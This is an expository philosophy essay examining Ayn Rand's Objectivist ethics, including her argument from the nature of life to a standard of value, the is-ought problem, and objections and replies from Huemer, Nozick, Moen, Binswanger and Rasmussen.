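# Ayn Rand's Objectivism as a foundation for ethics

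## What is Objectivism, and what would it take to ground morality?

Objectivism is the philosophy of the Russian-American novelist Ayn Rand (1905–1982). It covers metaphysics, the theory of knowledge, politics and art, but most of the argument about it concerns ethics. Rand held that human beings need morality much as they need food, because they have to discover how to live and can get it wrong. A moral code, in her view, is the knowledge of how to get it right, and it does not come from God, society, agreement or feelings. From this view she drew the conclusions that made her both famous and disliked: that each person's own happiness is his highest moral purpose, that nobody may start using force against anyone else, and that unregulated capitalism is the only just economic system.

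Rand grew up in St Petersburg as Alissa Rosenbaum, lived through the revolution, and left the Soviet Union in the mid-1920s for the United States, where she found work in Hollywood. *The Fountainhead* (1943) made her famous. *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), her last novel, is about a strike by the inventors, scientists and industrialists on whom everyone else depends. The strike's leader, John Galt, sets out her philosophy in a long speech. Her most compact statement of the ethics is "The Objectivist Ethics", a lecture that Rand (1961) gave at the University of Wisconsin and later included in *The Virtue of Selfishness* (1964). She quotes Galt in it at several of the main steps of the argument.

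Academic philosophers mostly ignore Rand, and many are openly scornful. Leiter (2009) asked readers of his widely read philosophy blog which person they most wished the media would stop calling a philosopher, and 75 percent of respondents chose Rand. The poll was informal, and according to Thomas (2011), in *Myth*, the only other choices were Jacques Derrida and Leo Strauss, so the figure is evidence of dislike and little else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) gives some reasons for the dislike. She seldom answered possible objections, dismissed other philosophers after cursory reading and wrote with contempt, and many of her admirers behaved like a cult; some of those who do read her find that her arguments too often fail to support her conclusions. Her politics may also count against her, but an essay from the Rotman Institute of Philosophy in Canada points out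 that professors constantly assign Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which is also libertarian. New Ideal's *Why Can’t Professional Philosophers Get Rand Right?*, an article from the Ayn Rand Institute, replies that critics look for a tidy deduction when Rand is offering an explanation of why human beings need a moral code at all. That seems a fair point about how to read her, but it doesn't settle whether she is right, since an explanation also fails if something else accounts for the same facts as well or better.

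Objectivism is easy to confuse with moral objectivism, the general view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. A Catholic who believes lying is a sin even when everybody does it is a moral objectivist, and so is an atheist who believes slavery was wrong when most people approved of it. Neither has to agree with Rand about anything else. Her ethics is an unusual kind of moral objectivism, and refuting her argument would not refute the other kinds.

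### What a foundation has to supply

Philosophers have long separated the question of how people know their obligations from the question of what grounds those obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* sets out the main answers to the second question in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Samuel Clarke held that moral principles are requirements of reason, while Samuel Pufendorf held that moral obligation comes from God's will. Shaftesbury and Francis Hutcheson traced it to human nature, which they believed includes a sense that approves of some conduct and disapproves of other conduct. Rand's view is near theirs because she also starts from human nature, but she appeals to its survival needs rather than its feelings.

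Suppose a pharmacist has promised her last course of an antibiotic to a customer who is coming at noon, but at eleven a sicker stranger walks in and asks for it. A foundation for ethics has to provide a standard that makes one of her choices right and the other wrong. It also has to give her a reason to do the right thing even when she would rather not. And because both customers need the drug, it has to give them something to appeal to besides their own wants.

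Doing all of this at once is hard. If the standard is the greatest total happiness, the two customers have a common measure, but the pharmacist may well ask why the total should matter to her. If the standard is her own good, she hardly needs to ask why she should care, but the customers have no obvious reason to accept her good as the measure of anything.

### The rival theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that "whether an act is morally right depends only on consequences". Its best-known form, the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone's equally. A utilitarian pharmacist gives the antibiotic to the stranger if that does the most good overall. The broken promise matters to her only through its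 effects, such as the first customer's worsening illness and the neighbourhood's loss of trust in her word.

Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong, and others obligatory, even when breaking the rule would have better results. Cummiskey (2020), in *Consequentialism*, describes deontological theories as those that defend the intrinsic rightness and wrongness of actions. A deontologist pharmacist keeps the drug for the customer to whom she promised it, although the stranger would gain somewhat more from it. (Most deontologists let a promise give way in a grave emergency. They are firmer about prohibitions, for instance on stealing a third person's medicine to treat the stranger.)

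Ethical egoism is the view that each person ought to do what best serves his own interests. An egoist pharmacist asks which choice is better for her in the long run, and she may keep a promise because her livelihood depends on her reputation. Ethical egoism differs from the psychological claim that everyone is already selfish. Rand did not believe that claim, and she spent much of her career objecting that people sacrifice themselves.

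These theories disagree partly about who has reason to promote whose good. A value is agent-neutral if it gives everyone a reason to promote it. If the stranger's recovery has this kind of value, the pharmacist, her landlord and a passer-by all have some reason to help bring it about. A value is agent-relative if it is good for a particular person and gives that person a reason that others may lack. For example, the pharmacist has a reason to protect her own health that the passer-by does not share. Utilitarians take happiness to be agent-neutral, while egoists hold that all values are agent-relative. Deontologists usually make duties agent-relative too, since the pharmacist's duty is to keep her own promise, not to maximise the number of promises kept in the town.

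Some philosophers call a theory consequentialist only if it is agent-neutral. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, use a broader definition that includes egoism, because egoists also judge acts only by their results. People who argue over whether Rand is a consequentialist may therefore only disagree about the word's definition. The narrower definition is clearer for comparing her with Bentham and Mill, since she differs from them mainly over whose good counts.

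The deontologist Immanuel Kant distinguished hypothetical from categorical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative applies only to someone with a certain aim, as in "you ought to finish the whole course of antibiotics if you want to be rid of the infection." A categorical imperative applies whatever one's aims. Kant would say "you ought not to sell chalk as an antibiotic" to a pharmacist who badly wants the money as much as to one who doesn't. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Rand's whole morality is hypothetical. There is no duty to survive, but anyone who chooses to live must value their own long-term survival as an ultimate end and treat morality as the means to it.

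### From "is" to "ought"

A theory that grounds morality in facts about human life faces a well-known difficulty, which David Hume raised in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He complained that moralists move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be the case without explaining the step, a deduction he found "altogether inconceivable". On the prevailing twentieth-century reading, Hume meant that no moral conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises, a principle the philosopher R. M. Hare named Hume's Law.

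The facts that an antibiotic kills the bacteria and that the patient will die without it don't by themselves imply that he ought to take it. The conclusion seems to follow because almost everyone silently adds a premise, either that the patient wants to live or that he ought to. If the premise is that he wants to live, the result is a hypothetical imperative, which doesn't apply to a patient who doesn't want to live. If the premise is that he ought to live, the argument contained an "ought" from the start, and its source still has to be explained by something other than more facts about bacteria.

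Scholars dispute whether Hume meant anything so sweeping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some take him to mean only that people cannot first arrive at the ideas of virtue and vice by reasoning alone and need feelings of approval and disapproval to do so. Once they have the ideas, they can infer moral conclusions from facts about what a character trait does to people, as Hume himself often does. This milder reading allows for a naturalistic ethics, but such an ethics still needs a source for the first "ought", and Hume found it in sentiment.

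Rand told an audience in Wisconsin that "the fact that a living entity is, determines what it ought to do", and she considered the relation between "is" and "ought" settled. That sentence only asserts the connection, so the support has to come from her argument that only living things can have values, because only they face the alternative of life or death. If the argument succeeds, then some facts about an organism are already facts about what is good or bad for it. It is a separate question whether those facts also give a person a reason to act, even if he is indifferent to his own survival.

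### Intrinsic, subjective, objective

In her 1965 essay *What Is Capitalism?*, Rand divides theories of the good into intrinsic, subjective and objective ones. She thought other philosophers got stuck because they saw only the first two options, and the name "Objectivism" comes from the third. Penicillin illustrates the difference. On an intrinsic theory, penicillin is good in itself, apart from anyone it might help or harm. On a subjective theory, it is good because the patient likes it or wants it. On an objective theory, it is good *for* this patient because he has a bacterial infection and penicillin kills the bacteria, but it is useless to his neighbour who has a virus and dangerous to his sister who is allergic. Nobody's wishes change these facts, yet it makes no sense to ask how good penicillin is without also asking, as Rand regularly did, "Of value to whom and for what?"

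Rand's own example in the essay is a stenographer struggling to make a living. A microscope is no use to her, but a lipstick may make the difference between self-confidence and self-doubt, so she is right to buy the lipstick even though microscopes matter more to science. Rand denied that this makes value subjective. If the stenographer spends all her money on cosmetics and then can't pay for a doctor's visit that requires a microscope when she falls ill, she has misjudged her own good, however much she wanted the lipstick.

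Rand's meaning of "objective" isn't altogether clear. In a single paragraph she calls the good "an aspect of reality in relation to man" and also an evaluation of the facts by a human mind according to a rational standard. On the first description, penicillin was good for infected people before Alexander Fleming discovered it, but on the second it seems to have become a value only when someone had recognised what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that commentators disagree about how to interpret her on this point. The difference matters for the question of force, because it is much easier to argue that nobody can impose a value on another person if nothing is a value to a person until his own mind has grasped it.

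I would expect a utilitarian to object to the division on other grounds, and with some justice.

He can agree that penicillin is good only for someone, and that a patient's recovery is good for the patient, but he holds that everyone has a reason to bring that recovery about. So a value can be relational in Rand's sense, meaning that it is always good for somebody, and still give agent-neutral reasons, which apply to everyone. Her question "to whom?" rules out goods that benefit nobody, but it does not show that each person's reasons come only from his own good. Her egoism needs a further argument for that.

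### Two senses of "live with"

What a person can "live with" has two meanings. It can refer to what a life needs in order to go on, as when we say that people can live with one kidney but can't live without water. It can also refer to what a person can do and still respect himself. A man who has betrayed a friend may say in this sense that he can't live with himself, even if he lives for another forty years. A morality founded on what an individual can live with will look very different depending on which meaning it uses.

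Rand's official standard of good and evil is "that which is required for man's survival qua man", by which she meant the survival of a rational being over a whole lifespan, not just avoiding immediate death. She counts self-respect among the things such a being requires. Her three cardinal values are reason, purpose and self-esteem. She pairs self-esteem with the virtue of pride, which she explains as moral ambition, meaning that a person has to acquire the qualities of character "that make his life worth sustaining". In a passage from the novel quoted in Wright's *Ayn Rand’s Ethics*, Galt says more starkly that man knows "his desperate need of self-esteem is a matter of life or death".

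Self-respect is therefore a need for Rand, but it cannot also be the test of right and wrong, because a person's sense of his own worth may rest on a false standard. In *Atlas Shrugged*, for example, Hank Rearden, a steel manufacturer whose wife despises him, has an affair with Dagny Taggart, who runs a railway, and condemns himself for it. As Wright explains, Rand considered the affair justified and Rearden's guilt undeserved. The guilt still spoils his enjoyment of his achievements and lets government officials blackmail him into signing away the rights to the metal he invented.

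The opposite case is harder for Rand. If a man can lose his self-respect over an innocent act, it seems he could also keep it after a guilty one, given a low enough standard or a good enough excuse. Galt says that man "knows that he has to be right". But needing to believe that one is right differs from needing to be right, and a comfortable falsehood might satisfy the first need. Rand denied that it could for long. The villains in her novel stake their self-esteem on a lie and spend their lives defending it against the facts. A novel can illustrate this psychological claim without giving evidence for it.

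## How does Rand argue from the nature of life to a standard of value?

Rand argues for a standard of value in only a few pages of the lecture she gave in Wisconsin. Before taking up the usual question of which code of values people should accept, she asks whether man needs values at all, and why. She answers that he needs them to stay alive. She doesn't number her steps, but her reasoning runs roughly as follows.

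1. A value is "that which one acts to gain and/or keep." It is always a value to someone and for something, so values exist only where something acts for a goal in the face of an alternative.
2. The fundamental alternative is existence or non-existence, and only living things face it. Matter changes its form but never ceases to exist, whereas an organism that stops doing what its life requires will die.
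3. Therefore only living things can have values.
4. A chain of means can't go on for ever. There has to be a final end, and that end is the measure of everything that leads to it.
5. All the automatic functions of an organism, from an amoeba's feeding to the circulation of human blood, have a single goal, which is to keep that organism alive. Its own life is therefore its final end.
6. So an organism's life is its standard of value. What furthers its life is good for it, and what threatens its life is bad for it.
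7. Plants and animals follow this standard automatically. Human beings have to find out by reasoning what their lives require, and then choose to do it.
8. Human beings therefore need a code of values, and its standard is what human survival requires.

Rand spends longest on the contrast between human beings and other organisms. A plant that sprouts under a rock grows towards the sunlight without choosing to. Pleasure and pain guide both animals and people. Rand mentions the rare children born unable to feel pain, who seldom live long because a small cut can become a deadly infection before anyone notices. But sensations give a human being only limited guidance. A hungry man knows that he needs food, but not which food is poisonous or how to plant a crop. He has to think to learn these things, and he can choose not to.

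### Huemer's thirteen steps

Michael Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, restates the argument in thirteen steps to show what it depends on. In his version, (1) value is always relative to someone, (2) a thing can be valuable only to an entity that faces alternatives, and (3) non-living things face none, so (4) values exist only for living things. (5) Whatever an entity acts to gain or keep is a value for it. (6) Every living thing acts to maintain its life as an end in itself, and (7) it pursues nothing else as an end in itself, so (8) its own life is the only thing valuable to it as an end in itself, and (9) nothing but life is valuable as an end in itself. (10) Everyone should always do whatever promotes what is valuable for himself, so (11) everyone should always do whatever promotes his own life. (12) A person can live only if he is rational, so (13) everyone should be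 completely rational.

Huemer added steps 7 and 10 himself, because he thinks the conclusions don't follow without them. He also left out Rand's claim that a chain of means needs a final end, although she relies on it to show that there is an ultimate value.

The omission doesn't weaken her argument much. The Oslo philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2012) points out in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* that Aristotle argued in nearly the same way, and the reasoning seems to show that anyone who wants some things as means must want something for itself. But different chains of means and ends can have different final ends. A man may save money to travel and study mathematics to understand physics, and want both the travel and the understanding for their own sake. Huemer asks why there couldn't be two or more ends in themselves. Rand needs her claim about biology to get from "some final end" to "one final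 end, namely life".

Objectivists tend to object to listing premises at all. Harry Binswanger, a philosopher and longtime associate of Rand's, made this complaint in a 1977 letter to Robert Nozick, later published on Check Your Premises, the blog of the Ayn Rand Society. Binswanger concedes Hume's point that nobody can found an ethics by deduction alone, but he thinks the non-deductive step comes earlier, when people form the concept of value.

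Moen explains that this argument relies on Rand's theory of concepts, which holds that anyone who uses a concept must be able to trace it back to the observations it came from. In her view, people form the concept of value by observing living things act for goals, as when a cat chases a mouse and the mouse runs away. Someone who talks of values that have nothing to do with life is using what Rand called a stolen concept, one cut off from whatever gave it meaning. Moen compares this to talking about libraries if there were no books, or funerals if there were no deaths.

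Rand's argument that the concept of "value" depends on the concept of "life" is better than a bare appeal to the definition of "value", but it supports less than she wanted. Funerals depend on deaths, for example, but nobody holds a funeral for the sake of death. If "value" depends on "life" in the same way, life may make it possible to speak of values without being the purpose of those values.

### The indestructible robot

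To show that values depend on life, Rand asks her audience to imagine "an immortal, indestructible robot" that moves and acts but cannot be damaged or changed. She argues that such a robot would have nothing to gain or lose, so it could have no interests or goals.

Rand's robot differs from an animal in two ways, since it isn't alive and nothing can harm it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the example shows only that a thing that can't be harmed has no values. Real robots can break or run out of power, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it fails to find its charging dock. If having something to lose is enough for having values, then the vacuum cleaner has values even though it isn't alive.

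In *A Groundwork for Rights*, a defence of natural-law ethics that draws heavily on Rand, Douglas Rasmussen (1980) distinguishes living from non-living things in a different way. Someone can smash a boulder into gravel or rebuild a sofa as a bed, so both can cease to exist. But neither *faces* an alternative, he argues, because its existence is never a result of what it does. Huemer's counterexample is a storm cloud, which lasts only as long as it keeps absorbing water vapour. A defender could fairly reply that a cloud takes in whatever vapour comes its way, while a cold dog shivers and a hungry one looks for food. But the vacuum cleaner also looks for its dock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Rand could concede that anything with a function has values, fixed by what it needs to function well, and add that the function of living things is to survive well. Her ethics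 would lose little, since whether a vacuum cleaner has values makes no difference to how people should live.

It matters more whether the thing at stake has to be the valuer's own existence. Huemer thinks the robot example counts against Rand here. If the robot isn't conscious, or is conscious but has no feelings, desires or moral beliefs, that may be why it has no values, rather than its inability to die. And if it loves several people, has a passion for classical music and longs for philosophical knowledge, it seems to have plenty of values even though it can't die.

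Nozick had asked why the robot couldn't read *Atlas Shrugged*, find the arguments convincing and act for Objectivist values. Binswanger answers that one of the arguments it would find convincing is the proof that it can't have values. His more serious reply concerns a robot that gathers stones into piles and also leaves footprints. If neither makes any difference to the robot, there is no basis for calling the piles its goal and the footprints a side effect (leaving aside what its designers wanted). Pleasure and pain would make a difference to it, but Binswanger rules them out because, he says, they are based on life.

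Moen thinks an indestructible being could still have feelings. He imagines a robot that can't go out of existence but has the full range of human emotions, and would be very sad if its house burned down. He agrees that feelings evolved because they promote life and reproduction, and that they would gradually disappear in creatures that had become indestructible. But a feeling can exist without a biological purpose. He also imagines a patient who can buy an anaesthetic for $5 before surgery. Without it, the patient will be in agony, but the nurses will strap him down, the operation will go just as well, and he will have no psychological problems afterwards. He surely has a reason to pay, even though the anaesthetic won't help him live longer. So Binswanger seems right that a goal requires something at stake, but what is at stake can be pain rather than survival.

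### What organisms aim at

Even if only living things have values, it doesn't follow that each one's ultimate value is its own life. Rand draws that conclusion from her claim that all an organism's automatic functions serve to keep it alive, which is false of many organisms. Pacific salmon stop feeding when they enter fresh water, then swim upstream, spawn and die. A wheat plant moves nutrients from its leaves into its seeds and then withers, although Rand says a plant "cannot act for its own destruction."

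Huemer points out that natural selection favours whatever produces more copies of an organism's genes, including the copies its relatives carry, and favours survival only so far as it helps with that. A worker honeybee, for example, dies when she stings a bear to defend a hive full of her relatives. So if evolution gives organisms an ultimate value, it is the copying of genes.

In a footnote, Rand denies that insentient nature has any purposes. She calls an organism's automatic functions "goal-directed" only because by their nature they result in the preservation of its life. Huemer replies that this criterion is far too broad. An animal's actions also result in body heat and offspring. A rock that rolls downhill gains kinetic energy as a result, so by the same reasoning kinetic energy would be a value for the rock.

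Binswanger answers the objection about the rock. A heartbeat circulates the blood and makes a thumping sound, but clearly only the circulation is the heart's function. He argues that part of the difference is that circulation benefits the organism's life, while the sound doesn't. By the same reasoning, a rock's kinetic energy is a mere effect because it does nothing for the rock. Binswanger developed the theory in a doctoral dissertation that became *The Biological Basis of Teleological Concepts* (1990) and summarised it in *The Monist* in 1992. A later post on Check Your Premises credits him with anticipating several developments in mainstream work on the subject.

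Binswanger's theory can explain why rocks have no goals, but it has trouble with salmon. If an effect counts as a goal only when it benefits the organism's own life, then the salmon's swim upstream has no goal, which few biologists would accept. If benefits to offspring also count, the swim has a goal, but that goal isn't the salmon's survival. The argument may also be circular, because Binswanger uses benefit to life to decide which effects are goals and so can't then claim to have discovered that all goals serve life.

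Rasmussen's version of the argument could avoid this problem, because he holds that an organism's life is always life as the kind of thing it is, and that this includes developing into its mature form. Spawning could then be part of living as a salmon, even though it is fatal. But "life" in this sense no longer means staying alive, which is what Rand's contrast between existence and non-existence was about.

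Perhaps the habits of salmon don't matter much to human ethics. Moen calls this part of Rand's case "macrobiology, not normative theory." A man's heart keeps beating even if he wants to die, and that gives him no reason to change his mind. Rand herself insists that people's deliberate actions don't always aim at life; if they did, people wouldn't need a moral code to guide them. Man alone can act as his own destroyer, she says, and "that is the way he has acted through most of his history." So she can't derive the human standard of value from the behaviour of humans or other organisms.

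### Two meanings of "value"

Huemer accuses Rand of switching between two senses of "value", which can mean either what someone pursues or thinks good, or what really is good. An alcoholic acts to gain another drink, so by Rand's definition the drink is one of his values, even though it may be very bad for him. As Huemer reads her, Rand starts from the premise that organisms act to keep themselves alive and concludes that their lives are good. He thinks this conclusion doesn't follow.

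Something can also be good even if you can't act to gain it. Huemer imagines that you know you will receive a million dollars tomorrow whatever you do. You face no alternative, so you can't act to gain the money, but it would still be good to have.

Rand recognized the distinction. In *Individualistic Perfectionism versus Objectivism*, the independent scholar Roger Bissell (2024) quotes her separate definition of the good as that which furthers an organism's life. Moen agrees that she has both a descriptive and a normative definition, and he reads the normative one as a development of the descriptive one. On this reading, she can say without contradiction that the alcoholic values something bad for him, and in the lecture she does speak of a sadist who "values destruction".

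It is reasonable to call something good for an organism because it furthers the organism's life. Gardeners say that blight is bad for tomatoes, and this makes sense even though tomatoes have no feelings about it. Patrick O'Neil, in *Ayn Rand and the Is-Ought Problem* (1983), thinks Rand uses "good" and "evil" metaphorically when she applies them to plants and animals, but literally when she applies them to human beings. On his reading, the morally good is whatever sustains life and is freely chosen for that reason.

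But the alcoholic may agree that drink is bad for his life and say that he would rather have the drink. Rand wants to tell him that he is making a mistake, but she can't show this just by pointing out that the drink will shorten his life, since he already knows that. "Good for his life" has to mean something that he has reason to pursue, and neither of her definitions gives it that meaning.

### Nozick's objection

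The best-known academic criticism of the derivation is Nozick's "On the Randian Argument", published in *The Personalist* in 1971. Nozick did not object to Rand's love of liberty, and he called her "an interesting thinker, worthy of attention." According to Alan Forrester's *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), Nozick's main point is that life need not be a value even if nothing could be a value without it. Rand would have to assume that having values is itself valuable, and that whatever is necessary for having them is therefore valuable too. The same reasoning would also make having cancer valuable, because nobody would value a cure for cancer if nobody ever got it.

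Cancer is necessary for only a few values, so a defender of Rand might restrict the principle to what is necessary for all values. Nozick replies that being mortal and destructible would then count as a value. This is awkward for Rand in particular, because she holds that her robot has no values precisely because it is indestructible. The restricted principle implies that she should refuse a pill that would make her indestructible. But if her own life is her ultimate value, it is hard to see why she wouldn't take it.

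Douglas Den Uyl and Rasmussen answered Nozick in the same journal in 1978, and Rasmussen restated their central argument, slightly modified, in his 1980 paper. The argument follows Aristotle's defence of the principle of non-contradiction. Nobody can prove that principle from anything more basic, but anyone who denies it has to say something definite, and so relies on it. Rasmussen argues that anyone who chooses anything similarly relies on the value of human life.

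Suppose a woman decides to learn the cello. Playing the cello can be a value to her only because she is a living human being, to whom success and failure make a difference. It makes no sense, Rasmussen argues, to value something without also valuing what makes the valuing possible. So in choosing the cello she has also chosen her life as a human being. Even the sceptic who asks "Why should I live in accord with my nature?" has made a choice by asking, and has therefore already accepted the value he is questioning. (In this argument "life" means the life proper to a human being. *The telos of the Randian humanum* (2008), a blog post on the 1978 paper, complains that the word begins by meaning bare continued existence.)

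This account also suggests a reply to the cancer example. Cancer happens to make one particular cure worth having, but a person can value things without being ill. Life is different because, for Rasmussen, a living thing's life consists in pursuing values, so anyone who values anything is already engaged in living.

That does distinguish life from cancer, but it doesn't make life the *ultimate* value. Moen discusses a similar argument by Nathaniel Branden, Rand's close associate until their break, and grants for the sake of argument that everyone who acts must value his life to some extent. A hedonist can consistently agree, and even say that he values life passionately, because he can't have any pleasure without it. The cellist needs her left hand as well as her life, but she doesn't play for the sake of her hand. *Check Your Premises* quotes a form of the same objection that goes back to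 Eric Mack (1984): a person can consistently treat survival as a means to a life of dedication to God, the common good or the environment.

Binswanger's letter replies to this objection. He imagines someone who does enough to stay alive and then devotes his spare time to a project that doesn't serve his life. Binswanger argues that nothing identifies the project as a value unless it benefits the person's life in some way. His desire for it doesn't show that it is a value, because on the Objectivist theory desires come from earlier value judgements. Binswanger also argues that nobody has spare time in this sense, because every project uses energy and resources. A project that takes more from a life than it gives back is destructive, in the way that a habit can be unhealthy without killing anyone immediately.

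The point about identifying values assumes what Nozick was asking Rand to prove. The point about spare time is more interesting, but it counts against a project only if survival is the only benefit that could justify the cost. An amateur astronomer who stays up on winter nights to look at Saturn loses some sleep and perhaps catches a few colds. Binswanger can point out these losses, but he can't show that seeing Saturn isn't worth them unless he and the astronomer already agree to measure worth by survival.

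The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stronger version of the Objectivist answer, that any other ultimate end would lead to death if a person consistently adhered to it. As a prediction, this seems doubtful because, as Moen remarks, Kantians and utilitarians seem to stay alive. Forrester argues that anyone who doesn't choose to maintain his life has in effect chosen death, but that would follow only if life and death were the only possible ultimate ends, and a hedonist's ultimate end is pleasure.

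Elliot Temple, in correspondence that Forrester reproduces, gives an extreme version of the idea. Temple argues that someone who seriously wanted as much death as possible in the universe would have to reach all the other solar systems, which would require space travel, peace and capitalism for about the next million years. He is half joking, but his example supports Nozick more than Rand. If even someone devoted to death has to stay alive and be productive, then life and reason are useful for nearly any large purpose, so their usefulness can't show which purpose is right.

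### From "good for me" to "I ought"

Even if Rand overcomes all these difficulties and convinces the pharmacist with one course of antibiotics and two customers that her own life is her ultimate good, it doesn't follow that the pharmacist should serve only her own life. Huemer calls this inference the most egregious error in the argument. To conclude that everyone should always promote his own life, Rand needs the premise that everyone should always do whatever promotes what is valuable for himself, and that premise more or less *is* ethical egoism. Without it, an altruist who thought he should serve other people's pleasure could accept everything up to this point and conclude that he should serve their lives instead.

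Rand says that Objectivism "holds man's life as the standard of value" and each person's own life as his ethical purpose. The standard is an abstract measure that applies to everyone, as medicine has a general account of what human health requires, while the purpose is the particular life a person has to live. This distinction explains how the two fit together, but not why the purpose has to be one's own life rather than, say, the lives of one's patients.

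A defender can reply that Huemer has mistaken a definition for a premise. Moen notes that "value" is Rand's fundamental normative concept, and that she ultimately defines "ought", "right" and "reason for action" in terms of it. If "I ought to do this" just means that doing it serves my values, and my life is my ultimate value, then no premise about what I should promote is missing. But the altruist doesn't use "ought" that way. When he says that the pharmacist ought to help the stranger, he isn't making a claim about what would serve the pharmacist, so Rand's definition can't refute him.

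A defender can also go back to Rand's question about every value, "to whom and for what?" The stranger's recovery is a value to the stranger, but the pharmacist needs to know what value it has for her. Huemer thinks that this, too, begs the question, because Rand gives no argument against people who believe that some things are simply good. A utilitarian can also agree that every good is good for somebody. Rand's question therefore leads to egoism only if it means that nothing except what is good *for me* can give me a reason to act, which assumes egoism from the start.

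The most promising defence may be to shift the burden of proof. Almost everyone agrees that a person has reason to look after his own life. The altruist believes that the lives of others also give him reasons directly, and an egoist can fairly ask where these further reasons come from. Altruists have found this hard to answer. But "I have reason to serve my own life" is a much weaker claim than "I have no other ultimate reason to do anything", and someone who claims to have proved the second has to do more than ask his opponents to disprove it.

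Huemer finds a smaller gap at the end of the argument, where Rand moves from the need for reason to the demand for complete rationality. If she means that anyone who is ever irrational will die, her own lecture contradicts her, since it describes many people who survive for a time by imitating or robbing others. If she means that largely irrational people will probably die, it follows only that people should be largely rational. Binswanger's letter suggests a partial answer. He says that someone who could foresee how his whole life would go under every choice could just pick the best life and would need no standard of value. Since nobody can foresee that much, people have to act on principles. That gives them some reason to stick to a principle even when breaking it looks safe, although the reason grows weaker the more they can foresee.

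### Whether the gap between "is" and "ought" remains

O'Neil believes that Rand fails to escape subjectivity in the same sentences where she claims to have solved the problem of "is" and "ought". He argues that the first "ought" needs a source, as with the patient who may or may not want to live. If "one ought to survive" is a command, it needs a more basic command behind it, and so on without end. If it holds only for people who wish to survive, it merely restates a fact about means, and Rand's whole argument depends on somebody's wish.

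Binswanger accepts the conditional reading, and tells Nozick that all of Objectivism's imperatives rest on the choice to live. He denies that this makes living a goal like any other, since a person can weigh goals against each other only once he has chosen to live. Even so, he and O'Neil agree that Rand gets from facts to an "ought" only with the help of an end that someone has adopted.

Rasmussen's argument from choice was meant to improve on this. If it worked, "since you choose anything at all" would replace "if you want to live", and the answer would apply to anyone who raised the question. Den Uyl and Rasmussen (1983), in *In Defense of Natural End Ethics*, defended their interpretation of Rand against O'Neil. More recently, in *More Different Than You Think*, Den Uyl and Rasmussen (2024) reply to Bissell that their own theory, individualistic perfectionism, is further from the Objectivist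 ethics than he supposes. The argument from choice shows at most that a person who chooses something must place some value on his life, so the "ought" it yields is weak. It would require the hedonist and the astronomer to take reasonable care of themselves, which they probably do already.

O'Neil also observes that people don't feel moral outrage when someone ignores a conditional "ought". If a man wants an end but refuses to take the obvious means to it, others are surprised and may decide he is misinformed, illogical or even crazy. Rand, however, did feel moral outrage. She called the refusal to think man's basic vice and the source of all his evils, which is a much harsher judgment than saying he is going the wrong way about getting what he wants.

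## Does morality depend on a choice to live?

Rand didn't think anyone has a duty to stay alive. In her essay "Causality Versus Duty", she tells of an old woman who, when a man says she's got to do something, answers, "Mister, there's nothing I've got to do except die." Rand thinks ethics should start there. People face a great many "musts", she writes, but each has an "if" attached. You must eat if you want to survive, work if you want to eat, and think if you want to work. No further "must" requires anyone to want to survive. Rand calls living a man's "basic act of choice", and says that if he doesn't choose to live, "nature will take its course."

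It took Rand years to reach this position. In *Ayn Rand's Ethics From The Fountainhead to Atlas Shrugged* (2023), Darryl Wright follows her notes for *The Moral Basis of Individualism*, a book she planned after *The Fountainhead*. She meant to begin it with an axiom: "Man exists and must survive as man." That "must" included the claim that people should want to survive. When she imagined someone asking why he had to find his survival desirable, she replied that he didn't have to, and could admit it wasn't desirable and "get out of the way". Wright points out that she would hardly have made such a concession about a self-evident truth like the law of identity, since she would have considered anyone who denied it mistaken.

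By the time she wrote Galt's speech, Rand had replaced the axiom about survival with "a single choice: to live". On Wright's reading, she now held that survival itself is, strictly speaking, neither desirable nor undesirable, because words such as "desirable" and "should" get their meaning from the goal of staying alive and so can't apply to that goal. Michael Huemer's *Instrumentalist Egoism* (Cato Unbound, 2010) also takes "Causality Versus Duty" as evidence that she believed in a choice prior to morality, and that by "living" she meant not dying.

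This view is attractive because it explains how morality comes to bind us. Khawaja (2000), in *Comments on Tara Smith's Viable Values*, remarks that philosophers who believe in unchosen duties say that these duties "bind" us, as if with a cord, but don't explain how the cord came to be there. On Rand's view, each person binds himself by choosing to live. The difficulty is that a person who doesn't make this choice is not bound by morality.

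### An "ought" before the foundation, or none at all

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Rand, by Neera Badhwar and Roderick Long, presents this difficulty as a dilemma. If people ought to choose life, then Rand has derived an "ought" from another "ought" that comes before her foundation. If the choice isn't a moral one, then suicide can never be wrong, even when someone kills himself for cowardly, irresponsible or unjust reasons.

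Badhwar and Long call the second view obviously incoherent. That seems too strong, since a person can hold the view without contradicting himself, but it is very hard to believe. Suppose a father kills himself to avoid paying for the care of a child he has promised to support. Rand says in her essay that a rational man scrupulously honours the obligations he has chosen. But the father's reason for honouring them was that doing so served his life, which he no longer wants. If every "ought" depends on the choice to live, his promise no longer binds him.

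Khawaja separates two objections. The first is that people can escape a morality that depends on a choice, although justice, at least, is supposed to apply to everyone. The second is that the choice is arbitrary, because all reasons come after it and so nobody can give a reason for it to a person who hasn't made it. A morality built on an arbitrary choice seems arbitrary too. Kelley (2010), in *Choosing Life*, reports that critics who call the choice arbitrary compare Rand with Hume, who held that reason can tell us how to reach our ends but not which ends to have. They also compare her with Jean-Paul Sartre, for whom valuing something was an entirely free act of consciousness.

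### The suicide bomber

Badhwar and Long's hardest case is a man who no longer wants to live and plans to blow himself up on a crowded bus. If morality is only a means to long-term survival, and choosing death isn't immoral, he apparently does nothing wrong.

An Objectivist might first question whether the suicide bomber has really rejected life. If he expects to wake up in paradise, he wants to go on living and is mistaken about how to do it. If he is dying for a cause, Kelley would say that the bomber has made something other than life his highest value, which is a "subjective whim" that denies the facts. These replies may apply to many actual bombers, but not to one who is sick of life and hates people who aren't.

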